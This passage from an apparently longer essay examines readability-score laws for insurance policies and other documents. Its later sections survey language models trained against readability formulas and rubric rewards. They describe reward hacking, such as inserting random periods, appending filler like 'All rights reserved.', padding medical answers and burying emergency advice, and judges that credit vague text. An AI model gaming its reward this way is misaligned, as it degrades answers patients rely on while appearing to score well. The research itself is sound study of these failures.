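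Florida raised the minimum score to 45 for policies filed since October 1983. Florida Senate's *Readable language in insurance policies* (2023) gives the full rule, and Florida Senate's *The Insurance Contract* (2025) shows that it was still in the state's code. An insurer must also avoid "unnecessarily long, complicated, or obscure words", separate its paragraphs and make its section titles stand out. The law gives step-by-step instructions for calculating the score but no way to measure obscurity. Insurance Journal's *I'm not convinced the readability laws work* (2019) complains that the law ignores vocabulary, which overlooks the requirement about obscure words. Its main objection is that rules like this don't address what a policy covers. It also gives the Florida section itself a score of 50.

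*Grounds for disapproval* (Florida Senate, 2023) requires Florida's regulator to reject a policy form that breaks the insurance code. If a noncomplying policy reaches customers anyway, it remains valid and applies as though it had complied (*Validity of noncomplying contracts*, Florida Senate, 2025). This protects a customer whose policy leaves out a required benefit, because a court can read the benefit into the contract. It probably does little for a customer misled by difficult wording, because it is hard to see how a court could apply a policy as though its sentences were shorter.

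### What insurers can leave out of the count

Florida lets insurers exclude some text before they calculate the score, including headings, tables, medical terminology, wording that the law or a union agreement requires, and any word that the policy defines. The model act has much the same list. Its drafters explain in a note that some medical and insurance terms have no simpler equivalent, and they did not want to penalize companies for using them.

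Excluding these words is fair to the insurer, but the customer still has to read them. Suppose that 100 words of a policy, in five sentences, have 170 syllables. They score 42.7, which fails in Florida. If "deductible" appears five times and the policy defines it, those five words and their 20 syllables are left out of the count. The remaining 95 words score 54.0 and pass easily, although the passage itself is no easier to read. A definition does help a reader who looks it up, and its own text counts toward the score, so the insurer has some reason to keep it simple.

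Punctuation can raise the score even more. Florida and the model act count any group of words ending in a period, semicolon or colon as a sentence. A 60-word sentence with 96 syllables scores 10.6. If a colon and two semicolons divide it into four equal parts, the average "sentence" has 15 words and the score rises to 56.3 with the same wording. Some of this increase is deserved, since a list of conditions is often easier to follow than the same conditions run together. But an insurer can do with semicolons what Flesch did with periods, even if the pieces aren't complete sentences.

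The model act also settles how to count syllables. If a dictionary gives two equally acceptable pronunciations, the insurer may use the shorter one.

### How common the rules are

NAIC's *Readability Requirements* (2025), a state-by-state chart the association reviewed in June 2025, lists 38 states and the District of Columbia as setting a minimum readability score or a maximum grade level for at least one kind of insurance policy. Nine states have no readability provision. The other three have readability rules but no required score or grade level. California, for example, requires companies to submit a Flesch score for individual disability policies but sets no minimum.

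Lawmakers have applied scores to other documents too. The last three rows of the table come from a list Sirico compiled in 2007, and the rest come from the chart.

| Document | Limit | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Life and health insurance policies | Reading Ease of 40 or more | Ohio, Tennessee and most other states with a limit |
| Insurance policies | Reading Ease of 45 or more | Connecticut, Florida, Michigan, New York |
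| Insurance policies | Reading Ease of 50 or more | Maine, Massachusetts, North Carolina |
| Health insurance policies | 8th grade or lower | Rhode Island |
| Credit life insurance | 7th grade or lower | South Carolina |
| Farm production contracts | 12th grade or lower | Illinois |
| Public assistance materials | 7th grade | Minnesota |
| City cable television notices | 6th grade or lower | Burlington, Vermont |

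The limits have little to do with how much is at stake for the reader. Burlington's cable customers were entitled to notices written at a sixth-grade level, while a health insurance policy in Tennessee can be written at a college level. Colorado requires a Reading Ease score of at least 50 for health policies, and in October 2025 it extended the requirement to credit life and disability insurance. But it requires no score for notices that cancel a policy or reduce its coverage, even though customers may urgently need to understand them.

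In Texas, certain health plan documents count as being in plain language if they reach the minimum Flesch score that the insurance commissioner sets (Public.Law, *Tex. Ins. Code Section 1501.260*). The NAIC chart gives that minimum as 40. A document can meet this rule even if customers can't understand it.

Officials who summarize these rules can mix up the scales. The chart describes a Rhode Island bulletin that requires health policies to have "a Flesch score of no higher than 8.9". On the Reading Ease scale, that would allow only policies harder to read than the auto policy that scored 10. The limit is almost certainly a Flesch–Kincaid grade.

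### Military manuals

The armed services wrote reading grade levels into their specifications in the late 1970s. For example, *MIL-STD-1752, Military Standard* (1978) matched the grade level of Air Force technical orders to the people in each career path who would use them. The EverySpec catalog of military standards lists it as cancelled. Its replacement was AECMA Simplified English, a set of writing rules and approved words from the European aerospace industry. These rules cover how to write instead of only grading the result, although some, such as the limits on sentence length, still rely on counting.

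MIL-STD-38784, the general standard for military technical manuals, has set a default reading level of ninth grade, which a contract can change. EverySpec's *MIL-STD-38784 Rev. A* lists a later revision as active. The military both sets the standard and buys the manuals, so in principle it can refuse a manual that doesn't meet the required level.

Navy personnel in the 1970s read at an estimated average of about ninth-grade level, but many sailors read below the average. *Readability Formulas and Air Force Publications*, a study of how the Air Force applied its own reading-grade target, found no economic or efficiency grounds for the choice of grade. It also found that the Air Force misused the Kincaid formula when checking whether publications met the target.

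### Consent forms that missed their own standards

People who volunteer for medical research sign a consent form that explains the risks. In the United States, a committee called an institutional review board must approve the form before researchers enroll anyone. Many boards chose their own limits on reading grade level because federal rules require understandable language but don't specify a grade.

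In 2003 Michael Paasche-Orlow and two colleagues published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* of the reading-level limits that review boards set for consent forms. They searched the websites of 114 American medical schools and found 61 that stated a limit, ranging from fifth to tenth grade. Many boards also supplied sample wording for researchers to copy into their forms. This wording averaged grade 10.6 on the Flesch–Kincaid scale. Where a board had set a limit, its sample text exceeded it by an average of 2.8 grades, and only 8 percent of these boards met their own limit.

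A likely explanation for this result is that nobody was checking the boards. A board that missed its own limit faced no penalty, whereas an insurance executive has to sign a certificate for a regulator. Applicants ignoring the rules can't explain the result, because the text came from the boards that were supposed to enforce those rules.

The true gap may have been larger. Sirico lists this study among those that relied on Microsoft Word for their scores, and Word versions before 2003 reported every grade above 12 as 12.0. Sirico also objects that the researchers scored passages much shorter than those used to derive the formula. This makes the individual scores less reliable, but it can't explain such a large average gap. It is less certain that meeting the limits would have helped volunteers understand the risks, because better scores often did not help readers in the rewriting experiments.

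### Different programs, different scores

A legal limit only works if everyone gets the same score for the same text. Sirico compared scores for a ten-sentence lease clause about a security deposit. He calculated a Flesch–Kincaid grade of 8.24 by hand, following the original Navy instructions. Word 2003 gave 7.4, and three online programs gave 7.118, 5.22 and 4.7. The clause could pass or fail a grade-seven limit depending on the program used.

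Much of the disagreement probably comes from different syllable counts. Sirico counted an average of 1.52 per word, while Coh-Metrix, the program that gave 7.118, counted 1.428. The formula multiplies this average by 11.8, so a difference of less than a tenth of a syllable changes the result by 1.1 grades, which is almost the whole gap between the two scores.

Sirico could not find out how Word's counting method works, because Microsoft treats it as confidential. He suspects that Word estimates syllables from the number of letters. In versions before Word 2003, the score could depend on where the user left the cursor. Programs may have improved since 2007, but an ordinary word processor cannot identify which words a particular policy defines or which sentences a state law requires. An insurer therefore can't rely on Word's score to comply with Florida's rule.

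Even with a perfect count, the formula itself makes errors. Kincaid and his co-authors described formulas as accurate only to within one grade level, but Sirico points to much larger errors in their data. The passage that sailors found easiest, of the Navy's 18, was at grade 5.5, but the Flesch–Kincaid formula gives it 8.4, so a seventh-grade limit would reject it. The formula gives 12.7 to a passage that sailors found to be at grade 16. Regulators can allow for such errors if they use a formula as a rough guide, but under a fixed limit, someone needs the power to make exceptions. The commissioner's discretion in the model act may be a loophole, but it also provides a way to correct for the formula's errors.

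### Rules that name no score

Some rules require clear writing without setting a required readability score. In 1998 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, adopted a plain English rule for the front parts of a prospectus, the document that describes an investment to buyers. Companies must use short sentences, everyday words and the active voice, and avoid legal jargon and multiple negatives. SEC staff who read a prospectus can ask the company to rewrite it.

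Giles (2026), in *The Error of Using Readability Formulas for Research and Practice*, quotes the commission's handbook from the same year. The handbook covers readability formulas and style checkers in a single page. It advises writers to treat the results as suggestions and says the final test comes "when humans read it".

The Plain Writing Act of 2010 is even looser. It requires federal agencies to write public documents that are clear, concise, well organized and suited to their audience, but it sets no readability score and rules out enforcement through the courts. Some of the insurance commissioners' other model laws require "plain language" without defining it, according to another NAIC document.

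Rules like these allow for qualities that no formula can count, such as good organization, and they can't fail a clear document for using long words. But they depend on a reviewer's judgment, and Duffy and U'Ren say many organizations turned to formulas partly because judges disagreed. The SEC has professional staff to read prospectuses, but a small state insurance department may not have the staff to read thousands of policy forms. That is the best reason for such a department to prefer a score.

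Federal agencies differ in their use of readability formulas. Giles reports that the Food and Drug Administration recommends eighth-grade wording for patient labeling, and that many agencies still expect applicants for funding to meet a grade level. However, the agency that runs Medicare removed a document that had recommended formulas with reservations, and its 2023 replacement doesn't mention them. Giles takes this as a sign that government support is starting to weaken, and advises technical writers to wait for the formulas to fall out of use. That could take a long time in insurance, since the NAIC chart shows score requirements in force across most of the country.

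### The Fog index in company reports

It is also hard for outsiders to measure compliance with a rule that sets no required score. Accounting researchers have long used readability formulas to judge whether companies write clearly, often because they suspect that managers hide bad news in difficult prose.

Giles describes studies from around 1950 in which Siroon Pashalian and William Crissy scored the annual reports of America's largest companies and found Reading Ease scores from 6 to 58. Soper and Dolphin repeated this in 1964 and found no improvement between 1948 and 1961. Later studies conflict on whether companies hide bad news in hard-to-read reports. A 2006 study of 513 Malaysian companies found no significant support for the idea. A study of 12,742 annual reports found that companies in areas with more political corruption wrote less readable reports.

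These studies mostly assumed that the formulas were valid. John Courtis, who used Flesch Reading Ease to look for concealed losses in Hong Kong, warned in 1998 that the scores could mislead until an accounting researcher had compared them with a test of reading comprehension. By Giles's account, researchers kept choosing the formula because it was easy to compute and allowed comparison with earlier studies, which are practical reasons to use it but don't show that it is valid.

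The best-known criticism came in 2014 from the finance professors Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald, who examined the Fog index in annual filings to the SEC. The index adds the average sentence length to the percentage of words with three or more syllables, and multiplies the total by 0.4. In company filings, many of those long words are terms investors already know, such as "company", "financial", "operations" and "management". If such words make up a tenth of a filing, they alone add four grade levels to its score. Loughran and McDonald also argued that sentence length is hard to measure reliably in these documents because they contain many tables, lists and abbreviations.

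They proposed using the report's file size instead, and found that it predicted outcomes such as how much a company's share price moved after the filing better than the Fog index did. This is good evidence against using the Fog index for that purpose. It is weaker evidence that file size measures readability, because a company with a complicated business may have both a longer report and a more volatile share price. Neither measure tests whether investors understand the report. File size would also be a strange target for a regulator, since a company could improve its score by leaving out information.

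### Whether a crude floor is better than none

Supporters of the insurance laws can accept nearly all of these criticisms. A minimum score doesn't have to rank good policies correctly if it keeps the worst ones off the market. Few documents that score 10 are easy to read, and an insurer that has to reach 40 must at least revise a text it might otherwise have reprinted for decades. NAIC's drafters recommended giving companies up to five years to comply because they expected the industry to "totally redraft its policy portfolio". A team that redrafts a whole policy may also reorganize it and cut unnecessary provisions, and the jury-instruction experiments suggest that this kind of rewriting can help a great deal.

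States often dictate the content of policies in old legal wording. The model act also encourages clear writing by letting a policy that meets the readability standards depart from those requirements, as long as customers keep at least as much protection. This freedom may do more for clarity than the score itself.

Some regulators remain dissatisfied. InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC Takes on Readability of Insurance Policies* reports a meeting at which some participants said that state standards were well above what most consumers can understand, which is consistent with a minimum score of 40. Elizabeth Sammis, then Maryland's acting insurance commissioner, said her own staff had trouble deciphering the water-damage provisions in homeowners' policies. Her example is weaker evidence about readability laws, because the 2025 NAIC chart lists a minimum score in Maryland only for health insurance.

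The fairest test would be to give some customers an insurer's old policy and others the version rewritten to comply with the law, then ask both groups what they are covered for. The consent-form and company-report studies can't replace this test because they scored documents without questioning readers. The comparison would also have to separate the effect of the score from the effects of the larger type, the table of contents and the general redrafting that came with it.

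Without such a comparison, the defense is most convincing for policies that start far below the minimum and for insurers that rewrite them in good faith. It is weakest when an insurer uses semicolons and definitions to raise a policy's score from 42 to 45, because the insurer can then certify a policy that is no easier to read.

The defense also rests on the assumption that the alternative to a crude standard is no standard. The model act weakens that assumption because it bars any other state law on simplifying language from applying to the policies it covers. If a state adopted this clause and also had a law requiring insurers to test their wording on customers, those policies would be exempt from the testing requirement but would still need to meet the score.

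## Language models trained and graded on readability formulas

An insurer has to pay someone to edit a policy to improve its score, whereas a computer program can try thousands of versions of a text at almost no cost. The program can therefore easily find a formula's weaknesses, even if nobody is looking for them.

Researchers have compared text-simplification programs by their Flesch–Kincaid grades since about 2010. Tanprasert and Kauchak (2021), in *Flesch-Kincaid is Not a Text Simplification Evaluation Metric*, showed that such comparisons can be misleading. They altered sentences that five programs had produced from news articles. One program, Dress-Ls, came from Zhang and Lapata's *Sentence Simplification with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which used Flesch–Kincaid as one of its measures of success. Dress-Ls's output averaged grade 5.02, while Hybrid had the lowest (simplest)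 average of the five, 4.78. When Tanprasert and Kauchak inserted a period at a random place in one of every ten Dress-Ls sentences, its average fell to 4.54, which put it in first place. With a random period in every sentence, the average fell to 1.42.

Another standard measure, SARI, hardly changed. It compares a program's output with both the original and a human simplification, and is higher when the program adds, keeps and deletes the same words and phrases as the human did. A stray period changes almost none of those words, so even a period in every sentence only lowered SARI from 0.363 to 0.361. A third measure, BLEU, is based on how many of the output's word sequences also appear in the human version. With a period in every sentence, it fell from 0.237 to 0.195. With one sentence in ten broken at random, it fell only to 0.233, and Dress-Ls then ranked first on all three measures.

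The original ranking wasn't much better. Hybrid had the best grade because it cut the average sentence from 23 words to 12. It never split a sentence, so it did this by deleting words. Its BLEU score was less than half that of Dress-Ls. Tanprasert and Kauchak recommend reporting sentence length and syllables per word separately, so that people can see what a program changed. Flesch–Kincaid was still the most popular measure in Cachola and colleagues' 2025 survey.

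### Training on the formula alone

Tanprasert and Kauchak worried more about programs that would exploit the formula without anyone intending it. This had already happened. *Keep it Simple* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) trained GPT-2, an early language model, to simplify news paragraphs, with a reward based partly on Flesch–Kincaid and partly on fluency and how much of the content survived. When the researchers left fluency out of the reward, the model learned by trial and error to insert random periods. Its version of a story about a Mars rover began "NASA's Curiosity rover. celebrated. A major milestone".

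In *Science Out of Its Ivory Tower*, Wang, Sterman and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Google's Gemma-2B, to rewrite scientific abstracts for people without a college degree. In pilot runs, the only reward was the Automated Readability Index, which resembles Flesch–Kincaid but counts letters instead of syllables. The outputs shrank to very short summaries, sometimes a single sentence. Because the index uses only averages, a model is not penalized for leaving out most of an abstract, and one short sentence can score better than a careful paragraph.

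Wang and colleagues replaced the index with separate rewards for familiar words and short sentences. They measured a word's familiarity by the logarithm of its frequency in Wikipedia, which is 11.8 for "big" and 7.3 for "colossal". They gave the reward for familiar words much more weight, because the model had already learned from examples to shorten sentences but still used technical terms. In their best model, using words that were on average 2.7 times as common earned as much reward as cutting the average sentence by 20 words. They also penalized the model for drifting too far from its starting version, noting that it might otherwise just repeat a common word such as "is".

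The original abstracts averaged 18.9 on the index, and the best model's versions averaged 12.5, about six grades lower. Roughly half of this drop came from earlier training on pairs of abstracts and simpler summaries, which had already lowered the average to 15.5. The rewritten abstracts rate as harder to read on Flesch–Kincaid, at grade 14, which is still college level.

A model trained on the index alone, which Wang and colleagues saved before it collapsed, reached 12.6. This was almost the same as the repaired model's score, but the two models wrote noticeably different prose. The first had reached its score mainly by shortening sentences, and its words were not reliably more common than before. The repaired model's words were about 1.6 times as common.

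The repair did not end the reward hacking. The new models sometimes finished a summary with "(show more)" or "All rights reserved." Adding the second phrase to a summary of eight 20-word sentences lowers the average sentence length from 20 words to 18. These endings became more common as training went on, and appeared within a few hundred steps when the reward for short sentences was larger. Wang and colleagues tried an extra reward to discourage them, with little success, and in the end used the version saved just before the quality began to fall, which is a sensible precaution but depends on someone noticing the decline.

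Three of the researchers read each model's versions of ten abstracts to check their accuracy and language quality. They found no invented claims, and the English was mostly good apart from the odd endings. But none was an expert in all the subjects, and they could not always tell whether a simplification was correct. For example, one abstract said zinc blocks the outward movement of part of a protein. The simplified version said zinc stops the parts from moving, and the researchers were unsure whether dropping "outward" made this wrong.

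Wang and colleagues used no human raters to measure readability. Raters would have cost much more, and the team considered readability concrete enough to measure by counting. That view is hard to accept because Cachola and colleagues found that formulas only weakly match people's ratings of scientific summaries.

### Mixing the formula with other rewards

Most researchers combine a formula with rewards for other qualities. Laban and colleagues multiplied the scores, so a text with perfect scores for simplicity and content but only 0.1 for fluency would get 0.1 overall, rather than the 0.7 an average would give. They also set the reward to zero if the new text was much shorter than the original or mentioned a name that the original didn't. They gave the model a target for how far to lower the grade level, based on what human editors had done with similar paragraphs, and gave no extra reward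 for going further.

Phatak, Savage and colleagues (2022), in *Medical Text Simplification Using Reinforcement Learning (TESLEA)*, instead rewarded a model with a weighted sum of scores for a low Flesch–Kincaid grade, common words and similarity to a human-written summary. Its versions of medical review abstracts averaged grade 11.8, compared with 14.4 for the originals and 13.1 for plain-language summaries written by the reviews' authors. But in a sample of 50 texts, the model's versions were about a quarter as long as the abstracts and half as long as the human summaries, so some of the improvement may come from leaving out the difficult parts.

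The formula may not have contributed much. Devaraj, Marshall and colleagues had trained a similar model with a penalty for jargon and no readability formula (*Paragraph-level Simplification of Medical Texts*, 2021). When Phatak and colleagues tested that model on the same abstracts, its output averaged grade 12.0, almost as low as the output of their own model.

Phatak and colleagues' model also made some false statements, for example that the evidence was current up to a certain date. Human summaries often contain such a sentence, and the model had learned to imitate them, so the formula probably wasn't the cause. Three experts gave 51 of its paragraphs an average of 3.8 out of 5 for factual accuracy. No patients or other lay readers took part.

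Rahman, Irbaz and colleagues (2024), in *Health Text Simplification*, worked with web pages about digestive cancers and combined two scores. One came from Flesch–Kincaid, and the other measured either similarity to the original or resemblance to sentences simplified by cancer nurses. They tried weighted averages of the two scores, got worse and less consistent results, and switched to the harmonic mean, which stays low if either score is low.

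Rahman and colleagues' most successful model, based on Meta's Llama 2, lowered the grade level only from 8.1 to 7.7. Several others ended up slightly above 8.1 even though the formula was part of their reward. A likely reason is that the researchers made this part of the reward depend only weakly on grade level. Lowering a sentence from grade 8.1 to grade 5 raises it only from 0.44 to 0.56. The Llama 2 model left 91 percent of the words unchanged, and nurse practitioners judged that 84 percent of its sentences preserved the meaning as well as the human versions did. The weak formula reward seems to have done little harm, but there is little evidence that it helped.

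Newer systems still use readability formulas. *RLDE* (Parkar, Marimuthu and colleagues, 2026) trains a program to edit essays, most of them written by people learning English. The program inserts, deletes or replaces a few words at a time. Its reward combines Flesch Reading Ease with measures of grammar and fluency, and it is penalized for changing the meaning or shortening the text. The essays' Reading Ease improved by about ten points. Without the penalty for changing the meaning, it improved by 14, but the essays shrank to 55 percent of their original length.

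Parkar and colleagues also tried removing Reading Ease from the reward. The average gain in Reading Ease fell from 10.1 points to 2.4, but the program still corrected nearly as many errors and preserved the meaning slightly better. The clearest effect of rewarding Reading Ease was therefore a higher Reading Ease score, though the essays may also have become easier to read, which the error and meaning checks don't measure. Three language specialists rated 200 of the edited paragraphs highly for quality and meaning, but nobody tested comprehension.

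Parkar and colleagues left coherence out of the reward because the program might have learned to insert empty connectives such as "Furthermore". Schoolbook editors trying to improve a readability score had done the reverse and cut useful connectives.

*Right at My Level* (2026) describes a system that uses no readability formula. It rewards a model for increasing the share of words at or below a language learner's level, and separately for preserving meaning and for coherence. The share of easy words is still a count, and a model could raise it by leaving out content that needs hard words, so the reward for preserving meaning is needed to prevent this.

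### Health information at a sixth-grade level

The American Medical Association and the National Institutes of Health recommend writing patient materials at a sixth-grade level or below, but many leaflets are much harder to read. A chatbot can rewrite them in seconds without extra training. Rahman and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 on their cancer pages. In one version, they explained the Flesch–Kincaid formula in the instructions. In another, they gave GPT-4 up to three attempts at each sentence, until the sentence passed an automatic check of its meaning and either reached sixth grade or dropped by three grades.

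With the repeated attempts, the average grade fell to 4.8. Three nurse practitioners then compared 104 of these sentences with human simplifications, without knowing which was which. They found GPT-4's version easier to understand in 51 percent of cases and the human version easier in 38 percent. But they thought the human version preserved the meaning better in 55 percent of cases, and GPT-4's in only 10 percent.

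Some of the points lost for meaning may have been for useful additions. GPT-4 expanded a nine-word line introducing the functions of the liver into more than 30 words about what the liver does, which Rahman and colleagues counted as straying from the task. The addition might help a patient, and the Google trial found its largest gains for medical texts in which a language model had added definitions. Nurse practitioners can judge whether a sentence is medically correct, but because they already know what a liver does, they may not notice when an explanation would help a patient.

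In *RepQA*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked 25 language models to answer common health questions at a sixth-grade level without medical jargon. The models often missed the target, mostly by writing too simply. Fifteen averaged below sixth grade on every type of question. To test whether the answers were still informative, Qiu and colleagues had another language model use them to answer multiple-choice questions.

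Qiu and colleagues also trained smaller models with a reward that fell as an answer moved above or below a grade 6 reading level or used more medical terms. The table compares two of these models before this training, when they were only asked for simple answers, and after the version of the training that cut jargon most. Accuracy is the percentage of multiple-choice questions answered correctly.

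| Model and type of question | Grade when asked | Accuracy when asked | Grade after training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, advice | 5.2 | 73 | 5.4 | 65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 6.6 | 75 | 5.9 | 68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, definitions | 6.5 | 87 | 5.7 | 85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reasons | 6.0 | 83 | 6.1 | 75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, advice | 3.6 | 70 | 5.3 | 75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, facts | 5.0 | 69 | 5.5 | 76 |
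| Qwen 2.5 7B, definitions | 4.9 | 85 | 6.3 | 91 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, reasons | 4.4 | 80 | 5.1 | 83 |

Training made Llama's answers less informative, even where the grade hardly changed. The pressure to avoid medical terms is probably responsible, because an answer about cholesterol drugs needs to name them. In one example, a trained model still mentioned statins but merged several other classes of drugs into one vague sentence. Qwen did better with training than when it was only asked to write simply, perhaps because the reward stopped it from oversimplifying. But after training, both models were less accurate on every type of question than in their ordinary answers, which were harder to read.

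A language model is a poor substitute for a patient in this test because it can extract a fact from a sentence that would confuse most people. The test therefore detects missing information much better than it detects confusing wording.

### A test with readers

Of these training experiments, only Laban and colleagues' included a comprehension test with ordinary readers. They recruited people online to read news passages of about 200 words and answer five questions on each. Some people read the original and others read one of four simplified versions. Everyone had to keep trying until all their answers were right, so the main result is how long this took.

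| Version | Average time (seconds) | Length compared with original | Speed after adjusting for length (original = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 174 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Laban and colleagues' model | 143 | 87% | 1.06 |
| Human editors | 163 | 108% | 1.15 |
| GPT-2 trained on the editors' work | 161 | 97% | 1.04 |
| ACCESS, an earlier program | 189 | 96% | 0.88 |

People finished 18 percent faster with the model's version than with the original, and needed about as many attempts. But the model's passages were 13 percent shorter, and after adjusting for length the advantage was only 6 percent. The human editors' versions did better on this adjusted measure, even though they were longer than the originals. With 244 usable results spread over five versions, the smaller differences are uncertain.

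The Flesch–Kincaid scores do not match this order. In a separate test on 500 paragraphs, Laban and colleagues' model improved the grade of every paragraph. Human editors improved 87 percent and ACCESS improved 86 percent, yet readers were slowest with ACCESS. On the Lexile scale, which was not part of the reward, the model improved only 72 percent of the paragraphs, compared with 79 percent for the editors.

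## Language models trained on checklists of quality

A rubric can include criteria that readability formulas don't measure, such as accuracy, relevance or tone, and a language model can check a text against them. If training on formulas went wrong mainly because the formulas measure only words and sentences, a longer list of better criteria might avoid the problem.

### How rubric training works

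Training starts with a prompt, such as a medical question, and a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria for a good answer. A language model often writes the rubric, because hiring experts for thousands of prompts is too expensive. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the example of a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The rubric has 32 criteria with a total weight of 233. Listing urgent warning signs is worth 10 points, avoiding a single definite diagnosis 9, and mentioning whiplash or muscle strain 7. An answer also gets 8 points for repeating the patient's statement that the pain came after a car accident.

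The model writes several answers to the prompt. A judge reads each answer and decides yes or no on every criterion. The reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

Reward = (w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here w₁ is the weight of the first criterion, and g₁ is 1 if the judge decides yes and 0 if no. Some criteria describe faults, and an answer scores better by avoiding them. An answer to the accident question that meets every criterion except the one about warning signs gets 223 ÷ 233, or 0.96.

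The last step is to update the model, usually with group relative policy optimization, an algorithm that compares the rewards of the eight or 16 answers to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how far apart the rewards are. It then makes the above-average answers more likely and the others less likely. Because of the division, meeting one more easy criterion than the others can matter a good deal when the answers otherwise score alike.

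There is some evidence that rubrics measure real differences in quality. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), an early account of the method, reports that judges with a rubric matched people's preferences between medical answers more often than judges without one. Training on rubrics also improved a model's results on a multiple-choice science test that has no rubric. So a rubric can help predict which of two finished answers people will prefer, much as a readability formula can help predict which of two finished texts they will find harder.

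### More complete answers with lower ratings

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 12,500 medical prompts. The training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, was fairly reliable, agreeing on 92 percent of verdicts with a panel of stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). The panel then compared the small model's answers to 500 prompts before and after rubric training.

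The panel's three judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when they could see the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent when they could not. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
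| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved. The answers had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800, and they contained more claims, including more false ones. As an answer met more of the criteria, the number of false claims tended to rise, but their share of all claims did not. The answers seem to have become less accurate mostly because they made more claims.

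Training on the Automated Readability Index had made texts shorter, but most of these criteria reward an answer for including more. Mahmoud and colleagues found that criteria for including something made up 90.2 percent of the rubrics' weight, and criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted content only 8.6 percent. They point out that listing the facts an answer should contain is easy, but listing all the ways it could be misleading or long-winded is much harder. The trained model met 60 percent of the criteria for safety disclaimers, up from 26 percent, yet its safety rating fell slightly.

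*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates such a gap with an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. If the rubric checks only the name of the capital, the answer gets full marks. The paper's remedy is to revise the rubric before training starts. One model writes bad answers that get full marks and another changes the rubric to catch them, for up to seven rounds. On nine sets of paired answers, the revised rubrics picked the better answer 77 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for rubrics that a model wrote in one go.

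Mahmoud and colleagues found a striking reversal, but the judges without a rubric also had criteria. They were given definitions of the first five qualities in the table and told to score an answer with several mistakes in a long list lower than a shorter, fully accurate one, which is roughly how the two models differed. Someone who wanted thorough answers could have written instructions that favored the trained model more. All the judges were also language models. They agreed with medical and science experts on individual criteria about as well as experts agree with one another, but they may not share the experts' overall preferences.

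The reversal was weaker on HealthBench, a test for which physicians wrote rubrics for 5,000 medical conversations. Completeness rose again and the overall rating fell too, but only from 4.64 to 4.41. Mahmoud and colleagues link the smaller decline to HealthBench's rubrics, which give more weight to avoiding faults, but the rubrics can't be the reason because the model had not trained on them and the judges did not see them. The kinds of questions people ask in HealthBench are a more likely explanation.

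### Credit for things that are missing

A judge can mistake a vague sentence for a precise one, an error that a program counting periods can't make. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the training with a cheaper and less accurate judge, GPT-4o-mini. They then measured how often all three panel judges rejected its verdicts that the model had newly met a criterion. In medicine, the share rose from 39 percent early in training to 65 percent. With the better judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

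The mistakes fell into three kinds, each about a third of the total. The judge gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, counted claims that the answer only implied, or accepted the right topic in place of the exact point. The better judge made the same kinds of mistakes in about the same proportions, but only about a seventh as many.

Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested how much these verdicts depend on the content of an answer. They took 1,000 answers that had received credit for a criterion and had another model delete everything that justified the credit, leaving only general statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0 percent of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8 percent. In one example, a heart patient asks how often to have checkups and whether this varies by region. The criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The answer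 only notes that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

Better judges reduce this problem, and they will probably keep getting cheaper. But the reversal in the table above happened with the better judge, so accurate verdicts on each criterion aren't enough.

### How easy criteria pay for a vital one

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the problem to summing the criteria. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and evaluated it with two measures based on HealthBench. Rubric coverage, the score on the detailed criteria for each conversation, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether an answer states clearly that the patient needs emergency care. It fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Most of the fall came early, and in a repeat of the training, appropriateness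 dropped by 20 points in the first 50 of 300 steps.

The answers covered more of what physicians wanted to see but were worse at giving the patient a clear decision. Physicians wrote the criteria for both measures, so the different results don't come from doctors disagreeing with a machine-made checklist.

One user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One criterion is that the reply should not bury the advice to seek care in a long or indirect answer. In another case, the advice to call 911 first appeared after more than 2,000 characters.

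Under a weighted sum, each criterion that is met adds a fixed amount to the reward, no matter how hard it is to meet. In the accident example, a model that leaves out the urgent warning signs loses 10 points but can gain 15 by repeating that there was an accident and mentioning whiplash, neither of which takes medical judgment. Reading Ease allows the same kind of trade, since shorter sentences can make up for longer words.

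The researchers also checked this incentive before training by editing the model's answers to 300 medical cases and recording how the reward changed. Naming a relevant medical item without explaining it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, no more than a harmless paraphrase changed it. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test made almost no difference. An answer that dropped its main recommendation and added an unexplained medical term could therefore score about six points higher.

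A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, applied the physicians' criteria in these tests. It agrees with physicians almost as well as they agree with one another, though noticeably less well on complex answers. GPT-5.6-luna, a model from another company, graded much more strictly, but its scores showed a similar decline, from 33.7 to 14.4. The decline therefore seems well established, though its size is uncertain.

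### Changing the length or the sum

After training, the model's answers were four times as long, so the simplest explanation is that it became long-winded. The researchers tested this and several other explanations by changing one part of the training at a time.

| Training of the 4B model | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
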